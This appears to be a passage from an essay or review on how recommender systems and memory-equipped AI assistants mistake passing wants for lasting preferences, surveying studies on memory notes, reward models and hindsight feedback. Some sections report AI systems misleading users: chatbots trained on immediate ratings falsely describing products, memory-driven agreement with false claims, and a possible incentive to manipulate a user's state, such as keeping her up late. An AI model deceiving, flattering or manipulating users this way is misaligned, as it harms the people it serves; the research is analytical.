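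Randomized experiments inside Twitter had already found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the most recent tweets. Yet when people judged political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones to the algorithm's selection. For tweets in general, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so the audit doesn't suggest that engagement is always a bad guide.

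Milli and colleagues also don't show that passing states caused the disagreement between users' choices and judgements. They asked for judgements straight after each tweet and didn't ask again on another day. Someone might read an infuriating tweet because it made her angry, or because she thinks citizens should know about such things even though she dislikes reading about them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and judging about twenty tweets in a row may have tired them.

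The researchers then simulated a feed based on judgement by keeping, from the roughly twenty tweets each person had seen, the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and contained less political hostility, but mostly because it left out tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

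Part of the reason may be that there were so few tweets to choose from, about half of which the algorithm had already selected. People might welcome polite tweets from their opponents if there were more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those less hostile to opponents, the feed contained much less hostility without showing people more from their own side. The researchers chose this rule themselves rather than deriving it from users' judgements.

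### Telling temptation from need

All three models that separate impulse from value give priority to the user's reflective preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat these as the person's "actual" preferences. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a platform has to choose which "self" to serve. They suggest letting users choose at the start between the proposed recommender and an engagement-based one, and argue that users would always pick the proposed one because it better serves the self that is choosing. But this shows only that people endorse their reflective preferences when they are being reflective, and they might choose differently when acting on impulse.

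People's behaviour doesn't show that the reflective system is right either. Suppose a recently widowed man can't sleep and watches nine old comedies. As in Ruth's case with p at 0.8, he is interested in the first five and watches the other four on impulse, so the model gives the session a utility of 1. But if each of those four also gives him comfort worth 1.5, each has a net value of 0.5 instead of -1, and the whole session is worth 7. His viewing record is the same in both cases. The model's figure is lower because it counts whatever people watch on impulse, after their reflective interest has ended, as worth nothing to them.

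The Twitter audit gives another reason not to assume that reflection is always the better guide. People who considered each tweet individually still preferred to see attacks on the other political side rather than on their own. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, which would make it a reflective preference as much as an impulse. A platform may still have good reasons to limit hostility, but it can't always claim that users would want this on reflection.

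A model with only temptation and enrichment can also misclassify a need as a temptation. A short answer is better for Ruth at midnight, so she isn't giving in to temptation when she picks one. But if a platform records her choices at midnight and collects her ratings on Saturday, it will see her choose short answers and rate long ones higher, the same pattern as with the gossip show and the documentary. The platform would conclude that short answers are tempting and long ones enriching, and might start giving her long answers at midnight, which would leave her worse off.

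To avoid this mistake, the platform would have to ask Ruth whether the midnight answer was right for her at midnight. If she says on Saturday that it was what she needed at the time, her choice and her judgement agree, and only her state has changed. If she says she should have gone to bed after five videos, her choice to keep watching and her judgement disagree even about that night. Her wants for that answer and for more videos both came from tiredness, but she endorses satisfying only the first.

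Needs also tend to ease when people meet them, as hunger does after a meal. But in the basic version of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulse to continue is as strong after the fiftieth video as after the first. A platform could check whether people become more likely to stop as they consume more. This is only a rough guide to whether they are meeting a need, since severe pain can outlast the first dose of a painkiller, and a craving for chocolate may go away for the rest of the day once someone gives in to it.

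People's calm judgements can also be wrong about what they need. The women in Christensen-Szalanski's study clearly needed relief from severe pain, but a two-system model would class their wish for it as a temptation because it conflicted with what they had said a month before giving birth.

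## How assistants with memory store a passing want as a lasting trait

Suppose Ruth had given her midnight request a time limit by typing "I'm wanting short answers tonight". An assistant that kept those words with their date could work out on Saturday that the request had expired. But assistants with memory usually work from short notes, and the time limit can be lost at any of four steps between her remark and a later answer.

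| Step | What happens | How the time limit can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The memory writer turns the conversation into a note | The note becomes "User prefers short answers" |
| Storage | The system keeps the note, perhaps with a date | Nothing removes the note when the night is over |
| Retrieval | The system chooses which notes to supply with a new question | It supplies every note, or picks notes by topic and ignores their age |
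| Reading | The memory reader uses the notes to answer | It treats a note about one night as a standing instruction |

Later steps can't restore information that an earlier step lost. If a note omits "tonight", a memory reader can't recover it, even if it processes dates carefully.

### How ChatGPT and Claude keep memories

ChatGPT has two memory settings. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, such as a dietary preference. The other lets ChatGPT draw on past chats in general. In OpenAI's example, someone who once said they like Thai food may get a lunch suggestion that takes this into account. This suits a lasting taste, but someone who only said "I could really go for Thai tonight" might get the same suggestion a month later.

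Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process called "dreaming" that picks out useful information from a user's chat history. OpenAI's score for how well ChatGPT follows users' preferences rose from 55.3 per cent in 2025 to 71.3 per cent in 2026. The improvement helps people whose stored preferences are accurate, but it also means the assistant will follow mistaken ones more reliably.

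Claude saves memories both on its own and on request, according to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says memory is on by default for individual users, though saving sensitive topics is off. Users can group chats into projects, each with its own memory, and can separate a project's memory from the rest of the account. Ruth could use this to keep a request for brief work emails from affecting her statistics course. It wouldn't separate her tired evenings from her free mornings, because she studies statistics during both.

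People can also write the misleading note themselves. Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it* suggests telling Claude "add to memory that I prefer concise responses". This suits someone who always wants concise responses, but if someone wants them only for one night, the note records a passing want as a general preference.

Removing a note can take more effort than creating it. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove the information completely, a user may also have to delete it from the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. A mistaken note can also affect training. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left that setting on.

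### What ChatGPT stored about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about real people. Eighty users requested their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law, which gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and donated the copies to the study. Of these users, 65 had stored memories.

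Only 84 of the memories, or 4 per cent, followed an explicit user request to remember something, and ChatGPT created the rest without one. The researchers identified requests by searching for terms such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests worded differently. The proportions may also have changed since OpenAI's 2026 upgrade.

The researchers had the language model GPT-4o classify the memories, and checked a sample by hand. The model found psychological information in 52 per cent of the memories. Desires appeared in 73 per cent of these, or about 38 per cent of all memories. Intentions appeared in 16 per cent of the psychological memories, emotions in 14 per cent and beliefs in 11 per cent. A single memory could contain more than one kind.

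Dash and colleagues classify desires and intentions as durable and emotions as transient. They conclude that ChatGPT mostly stores durable information, in line with OpenAI's policy of leaving out short-lived facts.

For desires, this conclusion assumes what it needs to show. The category covers preferences, wishes, aspirations and goals, so it would include both Ruth's wish for short answers tonight and her ambition to understand statistics. The researchers didn't observe how long any of the desires lasted. One of their examples is a note that the user "has expressed a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life", which might record an aim he has had for years or a feeling he had for a day.

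Personality psychologists often treat people's goals as fairly lasting, and ChatGPT may already skip many passing wishes. If so, most of the stored desires could be durable. To find out, someone would have to show the participants their memories some weeks later and ask which still held.

A note can also match what someone typed and still be wrong about how long it applies. GPT-4o classified 77 per cent of the memories as repeating or paraphrasing something in the user's history. "User wants short answers" would count as one of these. Other memories were ChatGPT's inferences. After one person asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy through the day, it stored a note that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. "Give me bands like Nirvana" became "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true, but the person might have been making a playlist for a friend.

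### How "is working" becomes "works"

*Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what models leave out when they write memory notes. Its benchmark, LAPSE, pairs statements that differ only in verb form, such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". The first suggests that the job may be temporary. The researchers gave a model each statement in a short conversation, asked it to write a memory note, and checked whether the note kept the verb form.

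In the main test, three models changed "is working" to "works" but left the matching "works" statement alone in 210 of 381 pairs. The opposite never happened. GLM-5.2 made the change least often, in 52 of 125 pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Flash most often, in 87 of 128. All 11 models that the researchers tried lost the distinction in the same direction.

Memory systems that developers can install also stored passing wants as lasting traits. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as its writer, mem0 did so for 49 of 128 statements, but with Gemini 3 Flash it did so for only 15. Graphiti made the same error for 47 of 95 statements and Letta for 62 of 90. The writers did better with statements from existing conversation datasets, where the three main models made the error in about a sixth to a third of comparable cases.

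The writers may have understood the conversation correctly. Notes about people are usually in the simple present, and putting every statement into that tense would produce the same one-way loss. The loss matters whatever its cause, because the model that later reads the note doesn't have access to the conversation.

LAPSE tests facts such as people's jobs, vehicles and lodgings, so applying it to wants is an inference. Verb form also rarely signals a passing want, because English speakers seldom say "I'm wanting". In "I want short answers tonight", the verb form suggests permanence, and only "tonight" shows that the want is temporary.

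The results for time phrases are therefore more relevant to Ruth. Mem0 dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes and "at the moment" from 104 of 128. It usually left a date instead, which shows when someone spoke but not that they were speaking only about that day. The researchers didn't test "tonight", but it might survive better because it is more definite than "for now", and explicit end dates survived in all three memory systems.

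Telling the model that writes the notes to preserve the tense eliminated the problem for GPT-5.6 Luna and a small Qwen model, reduced it slightly for several others, and made it worse for two. Keeping the user's own words was more reliable. In one experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote each fact both as an ordinary note and as a record with four fields: the user's words, a short restatement, the grammatical form and the date. The ordinary notes lost the verb form in 99 of 120 cases, while every record kept the user's words.

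### Whether the memory reader checks first

A better note helps only if it changes what the next model does. Panthi and colleagues gave reader models one dated note, a request, and two tools. One tool completed the request using the remembered fact, and the other asked the user to confirm the fact first. The table shows how often each model acted without asking.

| Memory reader | Age of note | Note with "works" | Note with "is working" |
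|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8 months | 64% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 month | 46% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 month | 53% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 months | 58% | 66% |

GLM-5.2 was much more cautious with the wording "is working". Gemini 3 Flash was also more cautious, but by less. DeepSeek's difference was small enough to be chance, and Kimi K2.6 was less cautious. Wording that makes one model more careful can therefore have no effect on another, or make it less careful.

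The four-field records restored the difference for GLM-5.2. With ordinary notes, the model acted without asking on only the "works" version in 23 pairs and on only the "is working" version in 19, so it hardly distinguished them. With records, the numbers were 113 and 18. Panthi and colleagues did not measure how often acting without asking was wrong, so their results show that the user's words carry evidence a reader can use, but not that using it leads to better decisions.

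A system could instead ask before acting on any old note. In the same experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note that was at least a month old, while Gemma 4 31B never asked. Asking protects against stale notes no matter how badly the writer worded them, but it interrupts the user each time.

Whether the assistant should interrupt to check a note depends on how bad a mistake would be. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the note no longer holds, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would be more than five times as bad as the interruption. A wrong grocery order probably meets that test, but a three-sentence answer doesn't, since Ruth can ask for more. The calculation also assumes that people answer the question correctly. Because of attribution bias, Ruth could confirm that she dislikes long answers when she only disliked reading them while exhausted.

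### When a note should expire

The simplest way to keep a note from outlasting the want behind it is to give it an expiry date. "Short answers tonight" could expire the next morning. Ruth has three tired evenings and two free mornings a week, so a permanent note would suit her evenings but make the answers too short in the mornings. A note that expires overnight wouldn't affect the mornings, but she would have to repeat her request every tired evening. Recurring wants like hers are common, as the earlier discussion of standing desires explained, and an assistant that relies on expiry dates treats each recurrence as a new want.

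Expiry dates also work better when the system enforces them than when the model reading the memory has to apply them. In one of Panthi and colleagues' tests, models kept using 59 or 60 of 60 facts whose stated end month had passed. In another, where models saw the note's date and could answer "unknown", they did so for nearly every expired fact. An empty expiry field can do harm too. When notes from Graphiti included the line "valid until: not set", every model became more confident that facts worded with "is working" were still true.

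Most remarks don't include an end date, so a system has to estimate one. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, trained a small network to set how long each memory should last. Its inputs are what the user said, the user's history and what the system already remembers. They included the history because the same kind of fact can be permanent for one person and brief for another. A fact's text alone explained at most 36 per cent of the variation in how stable it was.

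The system stores memories as small changes to a language model's weights rather than as written notes. After t days, each change keeps a fraction exp(-t/τ) of its original strength, where the network picks τ from five values between 25 and 20,000 days. After 30 days, a memory with τ = 25 keeps 30 per cent of its strength and one with τ = 1,600 keeps 98 per cent. Once a memory is weak enough, the model should answer "unknown".

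The researchers tested this on simulated users with histories of two to four years. The score in the table combines correct answers while a fact holds with answers of "unknown" once it no longer does.

| Kind of fact | Learned lifespans | Storing everything equally firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, such as a profession | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Brief but repeated, such as a routine | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Revised over time, such as a current project | 0.56 | 0.51 |
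| Very brief, such as today's lunch | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Mentioned once, valid for some weeks | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Learned lifespans improved results for every kind of memory except stable facts, for which results got much worse. This happened because memories shared storage, so a later short-lived memory could shorten the life of an older one. Giving long-lived facts their own storage raised the rate of correct answers from 34 to 75 per cent while those facts were still true. But it doubled the memory's size, and the system then detected only 27 per cent of cases where a stable fact had lapsed, down from 78 per cent. Even a version given the true lifespans made many errors, scoring 0.65 on average.

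The system strengthens a memory each time the user mentions it again, which suits a routine such as a weekly swim. This could make matters worse for Ruth. If she asked for short answers every evening she was tired, the system would build up a strong memory that also applied on Saturday. A want that returned only twice a year might fade each time. Ruth's want depends on whether she is tired, which a lifespan can't capture because it describes only how long something stays true.

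Another approach keeps old information and marks it as old. Song, Zhuang and Shi (2026), in *TEM*, stored every version of a fact in order and labelled the earlier ones "historical". They tested this with questions about where simulated users had lived before their latest move. A memory that overwrote old addresses produced the right answer at most 8 per cent of the time. One that kept them without labels was right 42 to 82 per cent of the time, and the labelled version was right 97 to 100 per cent of the time. The labels made little difference on a more varied set of questions about long conversations.

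This prevents a recurring want from vanishing, but the label may be wrong. TEM assumes that each fact has one current value. If Ruth asks for long answers on Saturday, her request for short ones becomes historical, although she will want short answers again on Tuesday. Storing the condition with the want would be more accurate, as in "wants short answers when studying late after work". That note doesn't need to expire, and it wouldn't apply on Saturday morning. The assistant would still have to recognize when the condition applies, and it can check the time more easily than it can tell whether Ruth is tired. Ruth's remark didn't mention tiredness, so whatever writes the note would have to infer the condition or ask her.

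### Accurate notes that don't fit the request

Even an accurate record of a lasting taste can lead to a bad answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for audio to help them sleep. The assistant finds a stored preference for music with a strong rhythm and recommends fast tracks, although the person doesn't want strong rhythms when trying to fall asleep.

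The RPEval benchmark gives a model a request and a stored preference. The model has to decide whether the preference should determine the answer, contribute to it alongside general suggestions, or play no part. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people were correct 86 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, 28 per cent for GPT-4.1, 12 per cent for GPT-5 and 6 per cent for a small Qwen model. When the preference should have determined the answer, the three larger models were correct 82 to 96 per cent of the time. Their mistakes therefore came mostly from using a stored preference just because it was available. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

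*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without memory on 1,700 questions. Some questions had nothing to do with the user's notes, such as a keen cook asking how two internet protocols differ. Others invited the model to agree with something false, or tested whether it gave nearly the same answer to different questions. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26 to 61 per cent. Part of that drop is automatic, because a model without notes can't bring them up where they don't belong. But the scores for resisting false claims also fell. GPT-4o-mini's score on factual errors dropped from 81 to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system.

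Hu and colleagues traced the problem to both retrieval and reading. The memory systems returned notes even when none resembled the question, and the models then gave each word of the notes more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. If the memory system returns Ruth's note, the note may outweigh signs in her Saturday question that she wants more detail.

Some products add the same notes to every conversation instead of selecting them. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts people have extracted from the main assistants suggest this is how they usually work, with a fixed set of memories placed at the start. The paper tested 18 models with this setup. In 200 cases, notes from one part of the user's life could affect an unrelated request, such as notes about schooling changing an answer about health. The median model failed in 53 per cent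 of them. In another 200, a stored belief could lead the model to agree with the user when it should have answered objectively, and the median model failed in about 97 per cent.

Those percentages probably overstate how often such failures happen in everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases likely to cause failures and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-5.2 leaked notes in 4 per cent of cases and failed to make full use of helpful notes in 23 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.5 leaked notes in 18 per cent and failed to make full use of helpful ones in 2 per cent.

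Filtering the notes before the model sees them involves the same trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only notes whose similarity to the request exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60 per cent reduced leakage failures from 50 per cent to none and agreement failures from 88 to 14 per cent. But failures to use helpful notes rose from 20 to 97 per cent, so the strict filter worked mainly by disabling memory. Having a language model choose the notes instead cut leakage failures to 31 per cent, raised failures to use helpful notes from 19 to 27 per cent, and hardly affected agreement failures.

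A filter of this kind can't do much about Ruth's note, because a preference about length isn't tied to any topic. A strict threshold would probably exclude "prefers short answers" when the question is about confidence intervals, but it would also exclude the same note for someone who always wants short answers.

Feng, Gan and colleagues propose a remedy for the reading step that uses clues in the request itself. Their method, RP-Reasoner, asks how likely the person would have been to word the request this way if they had wanted the preference applied. The probability of each possible intention is then proportional to

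P(wording, given the intention and the memory) × P(intention, given the memory).

Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance, based on the note, that Ruth wants a short answer. She then types "walk me through confidence intervals". If people use that wording 10 per cent of the time when they want a short answer and 40 per cent of the time when they want a long one, the chance that she wants a long answer is (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.12/0.19, or about 63 per cent, so a long answer is the better guess despite the note. But if she types "what is a confidence interval?", which people might use equally often in either case, the chance that she wants a short answer stays at 70 per cent.

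RP-Reasoner improved accuracy on RPEval by about 35 per cent and fixed nearly 80 per cent of a set of bad answers from a large commercial assistant. It is promising for requests that contain some sign of what the person wants, but it can't help when a tired person and a rested one would type the same words.

Telling models to rely less on memory might serve Ruth better on Saturday, but it also risks making them more likely to ignore preferences that matter. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested whether 16 systems could recall 1,000 preferences and, separately, whether they acted on them in relevant tasks. In one example, an assistant knows about a user's peanut allergy but recommends a dish with crushed peanuts, which could endanger the user. Even the best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall, and they did worst with those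 related to health and therapy.

### Learning when people want their memories used

Developers could also train a reward model to judge whether an answer makes good use of memory. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected data for this from 87 people, who compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on the person's memories and the other didn't. The researchers kept 821 judgements.

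With ordinary instructions to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory 39 per cent of the time, preferred the one without it 42 per cent of the time, and had no preference in the rest. When the instructions encouraged the model to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 35 and 49 per cent. The researchers chose pairs in which memory made a large difference, so the results don't show how often memory helps in general. People tended to prefer the answers with memory from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 but not those from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

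Existing automatic judges were a poor substitute for asking people. On the pairs where participants had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45 per cent of the time, while a language model acting as judge chose it 67 per cent of the time and a standard reward model that could see the memories chose it 81 per cent. Training an assistant with either judge would probably make it bring up personal details more often than people want.

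The researchers' reward model scores each pair on 12 features and learns from people's choices how much weight to give each. Some features concern memory, such as whether the notes are relevant to the question and whether the answer assumes more about the person than the evidence supports. The reward model predicted 73 per cent of clear preferences among people it hadn't seen in training, compared with 58 per cent for the language model acting as judge. Without the memory features, the reward model's accuracy was 67 per cent.

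This reward model addresses the problem of automatic judges rewarding personalization for its own sake, but it doesn't deal directly with passing wants. Headings and length, not relevance, had the most weight. Like other reward models, it learns from choices without any record of people's state when they chose. The researchers tested only whether it could predict choices. They haven't yet used it to train an assistant, so it isn't known whether people would prefer that assistant's answers.

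## Ways of collecting feedback that separate the two

A developer who wants to know what Ruth values, as well as what she wanted at midnight, has to collect more than clicks. On the working definition, a stable value is one that stays constant across her ordinary states and that she endorses on reflection. To test for constancy, the developer can record her state when she chooses. The developer can also ask her later, change the question, interview her about her values, or compare her choices with her ratings, mostly to find out what she endorses.

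### Recording the state

Suppose the app asks Ruth whether she is tired each time it shows her two answers. The developer can then split the reward r for answer x in state s into two parts:

r(x, s) = v(x) + d(x, s).

v(x) is the same in every state, and d(x, s) is the adjustment for state s. The formula alone doesn't determine the split, because adding 1 to v(x) and subtracting 1 from d(x, s) in every state leaves r unchanged. The developer therefore chooses a mix of states and requires each answer's adjustments to average zero over that mix. This makes v(x) the answer's average reward over the mix.

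In the earlier example, Ruth preferred the short answer by 1 when tired and the long one by 2 when rested. She uses the app on three tired evenings and two free mornings a week, so the mix could be 60 per cent tired and 40 per cent rested. The shared part v then favours the long answer by 0.4 × 2 - 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. The adjustment moves the comparison by 1.2 towards the short answer when she is tired and by 1.8 towards the long one when she is rested.

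With repeated observations, the developer could detect the difference between her tired and rested states much sooner than the gap in v. With 50 tired choices and 50 rested ones, the developer could estimate the difference between the states, which is 3, with a standard error of about 0.5. That is ample evidence that tiredness, or something that accompanies it, affects her choices. But the estimate of the 0.2 gap in v would have a standard error of about 0.26, so the developer couldn't tell which answer is better on average. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take about 670 choices.

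More data wouldn't settle the mix, because deciding which of Ruth's states should count, and how much, is a value judgement. If tired moments made up 70 per cent of the mix, v would favour the short answer by 0.1, and if the two states counted equally, v would favour the long one by 0.5. The ranking reverses when tired moments make up two-thirds. Even weighting the states by the hours Ruth spends in each involves a value judgement, since if a new job left her exhausted six days a week, the developer would conclude that she valued brevity. The calculation also assumes that a unit of preference means the same in both states, which choices alone can't establish.

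Even with the right mix, v measures only how constant a want is. The man who turns on every radio he sees would have a high v for radios. If someone cares about a neighbour's eviction only when she is angry, most of that concern would be in d, even though she might fully endorse it.

The method also needs a reward model that responds correctly to the user's state, and existing models don't do this reliably. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) gave three reward models the same answers to 127 questions while varying a description of the user. Compared with no description, describing the user as distressed and vulnerable raised one model's scores by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered another's by 1.12. The second model's scores fell almost as much when the user was described as driven and assertive, so it may have reacted mainly to the presence of a description.

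Harry and colleagues count any such change as an error because they think the quality of an answer shouldn't depend on who receives it. That principle is too strict, since a three-sentence answer is better for Ruth when she is tired. But the two models can't both be right about the distressed user, so adding "the user is tired" to a prompt won't make an existing reward model a good measure of what tired people need.

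*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduces datasets in which the better answer to a prompt becomes the worse one when the context changes. Fine-tuning a reward model to take account of context greatly improved its judgements within a given context. The paper also proves that the total error is at most the error from inferring the context plus the error from judging answers within it. For Ruth, inferring the context may be the larger problem. If the app guesses from the clock that she is tired, the short answer is the better choice only if the chance that she is tired is more than two-thirds, because a wrong guess loses her 2 and a right one gains her only 1.

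Asking a user which kind of answer she wants is more reliable than guessing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that some assistants already let users switch between modes, and Ruth could choose "quick" or "study" herself. They also warn that a reward that varies with context can give a system an incentive to manipulate the context. The arbitrary constants in state-dependent scores make this worse. Ruth's best answer scores 1.5 when she is tired and 3 when she is rested. Adding 2 to both of her tired scores would fit her clicks equally well, but her best answer would then score 3.5 when she is tired, more than when she is rested. An assistant trained to maximize its total score over many sessions could then gain by keeping her up late. To prevent this, the developer can use the scores only to compare answers within her current state.

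### Inferring the state from a conversation history

Some researchers try to infer what has changed from the person's history. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models can track preferences that evolve over many conversations. It defines the reward for an answer as depending on the user's current preferences, which the model has to infer. A model that relies on an outdated preference therefore ranks answers by a reward that no longer applies. This is the right way to treat a real change of mind, but the "state" in the formula is the set of preferences itself, so the formula doesn't distinguish between Ruth becoming tired and Ruth losing interest in statistics.

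*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) keeps a long-term and a short-term record of each user. The system takes its feedback from the user's next message. If she carries on without correcting the assistant or repeating her preferences, the system treats the previous answer as a success and moves both records towards the memories used for that answer. The paper shows mathematically that the two records separate a persistent signal from passing context.

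That separation depends on how long a signal lasts, so recurring wants like Ruth's cause the same problem here as they do for memories with learned lifespans. Silence is also ambiguous, because a tired person may accept a poor answer rather than type a correction.

To measure how much of what people express comes from their momentary state, Harry and colleagues collected three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different forum, and used GPT-4o to score the posts on 26 psychological scales. Between 72 and 74 per cent of the variation in scores was between posts by the same person, and the rest was between people. They concluded that state matters more than trait.

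The figure is a poor guide to the size of state effects because it combines them with measurement error. The average of three random scores has a third of the variance of a single score. If the researchers estimated the differences between people from the raw spread of these averages, as their discussion of limitations suggests, then pure noise would put 25 per cent of the variation between people and 75 per cent within them, which is close to their results. The scores contain some information, since posts in a personal finance forum scored higher for security and achievement, as the researchers had predicted. But their two scoring methods barely agreed on individual scales, with an average correlation of 0.06.

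### Asking after the consequences

Ratings given straight after a conversation depend partly on what the person expects to happen next, and an assistant can influence that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed collecting hindsight feedback, which people give after learning the consequences of an answer or seeing a simulation of them. The person talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a separate model simulates the outcome, and the person rates the assistant after seeing it.

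The simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, as long as the assistant's answer can't influence it. A shopping assistant that falsely says a television has a feature may earn a high rating right away, but the simulated television will still lack it.

Their main experiment was a simulated marketplace. A customer could buy one of three products or nothing, and could learn about the products' features only from a chatbot. A language model played the customer and gave the ratings used for training. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored -1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.67.

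After training on immediate ratings, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was -0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. Training on hindsight ratings instead lowered the average rating to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B also simulated the outcomes in place of a much larger model, which supports the claim that a rough simulation can be good enough.

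Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, questioned one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

| Outcome | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
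|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left people much worse off. This is strong evidence that people rate advice more accurately once they know its consequences. It is weaker evidence about momentary wants, because the researchers set the participants' goal, and that goal stayed the same while the participants' information changed.

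Hindsight can correct an urge that works by distorting someone's expectations. A man who is furious with his brother may want help writing a cruel message because he expects an apology in return. A simulation in which his brother stops speaking to him might change his mind. But if he wants to hurt his brother, the same simulation might please him. Simulating the outcome doesn't simulate his anger passing, so he would have to judge the outcome after he had calmed down.

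*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) models people's mistaken expectations. Its method assumes that people judge a sequence of actions by its rewards so far plus their own estimate of the rewards to come. In one example, someone wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left side of a grid will reappear on the right, near the treasure. The method can attribute her preference for going left to this belief rather than to a liking for the left edge. It could likewise separate the angry man's desire for an apology from his false belief about how to get one. But it assumes a single set of goals, so it can't separate what he wants when angry from what he wants at other times.

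A judgement in hindsight also covers only the consequences that have happened so far. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the period before the judgement lengthens, but the rate depends on how much the future matters. If each day counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, 92 per cent of the total weight belongs to later days after a week, and about 2.5 per cent does after a year. Asking Ruth on Saturday about Tuesday's answer would show whether she remembers it, but not whether it will help her in an exam three months later.

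### Asking again on another day

A developer can also wait for real consequences. In the two-week study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, whose results are only exploratory, a browser extension called BITE asked people to rate a chatbot conversation again when a later email shared enough words with it. The second rating came an average of 44 hours after the first.

Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 conversations with two ratings, and fell in 32 of those 40. Relevance ratings changed more often but less consistently, with 36 falling and 18 rising. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). The researchers tested five dimensions, and if nothing had changed, five independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23 per cent of the time.

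The participants' explanations are more informative. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another tried a recipe and found the instructions confusing, although she hadn't rated that conversation through the extension. Both had gained information, and nothing suggests that either was in an unusual state of mind when they first judged the answer. The second participant also said that the repeated questions had made her more critical of flattering answers. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was obvious. They didn't train a model on the ratings, so nobody knows whether this kind of data would improve an assistant.

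Delay can separate an urge from a value if the urge has passed by the time of the second question and the person judges the earlier occasion fairly. The second condition can fail because the later answer also depends on the person's state. If Ruth is rested on Saturday, she may underestimate how tired she was on Tuesday. Suppose people misjudge past states as they misjudge future ones, with the α of 0.37 estimated from the snack experiment. The short answer was worth 1.5 to her at midnight and the long one 0.5, while their values to her when rested are 1 and 3. Looking back, she would value the short one at 0.63 × 1.5 + 0.37 × 1 = 1.3 and the long one at 0.63 × 0.5 + 0.37 × 3 = 1.4. She would wrongly tell the developer that she should have had the long answer on Tuesday.

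Collecting judgements in both directions would help expose this error. The app could ask Ruth about Tuesday's answer when she is rested and again when she is next tired, and do the same for Saturday's. If she gives the same verdict on Tuesday's answer both times, her state when judging probably doesn't matter much. If she doesn't, the developer at least knows that her rested verdict isn't neutral. This would require four ratings for every pair of occasions, which many people wouldn't provide. Even the paid participants in the BITE study gave second ratings for only 39 per cent of the conversations, partly because the extension prompted them only when it found a matching email.

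### Changing the question

The app asked Ruth which answer she preferred, without specifying whether the question was about that night or her studies in general. It could have asked "Which answer do you want now?" and "Which would you want when you have a free hour to study?" If her answers differ, that is evidence of a momentary want. This method assumes that she understands the questions as the developer intended and that she can predict what she will want when she is rested. Projection bias makes that prediction harder.

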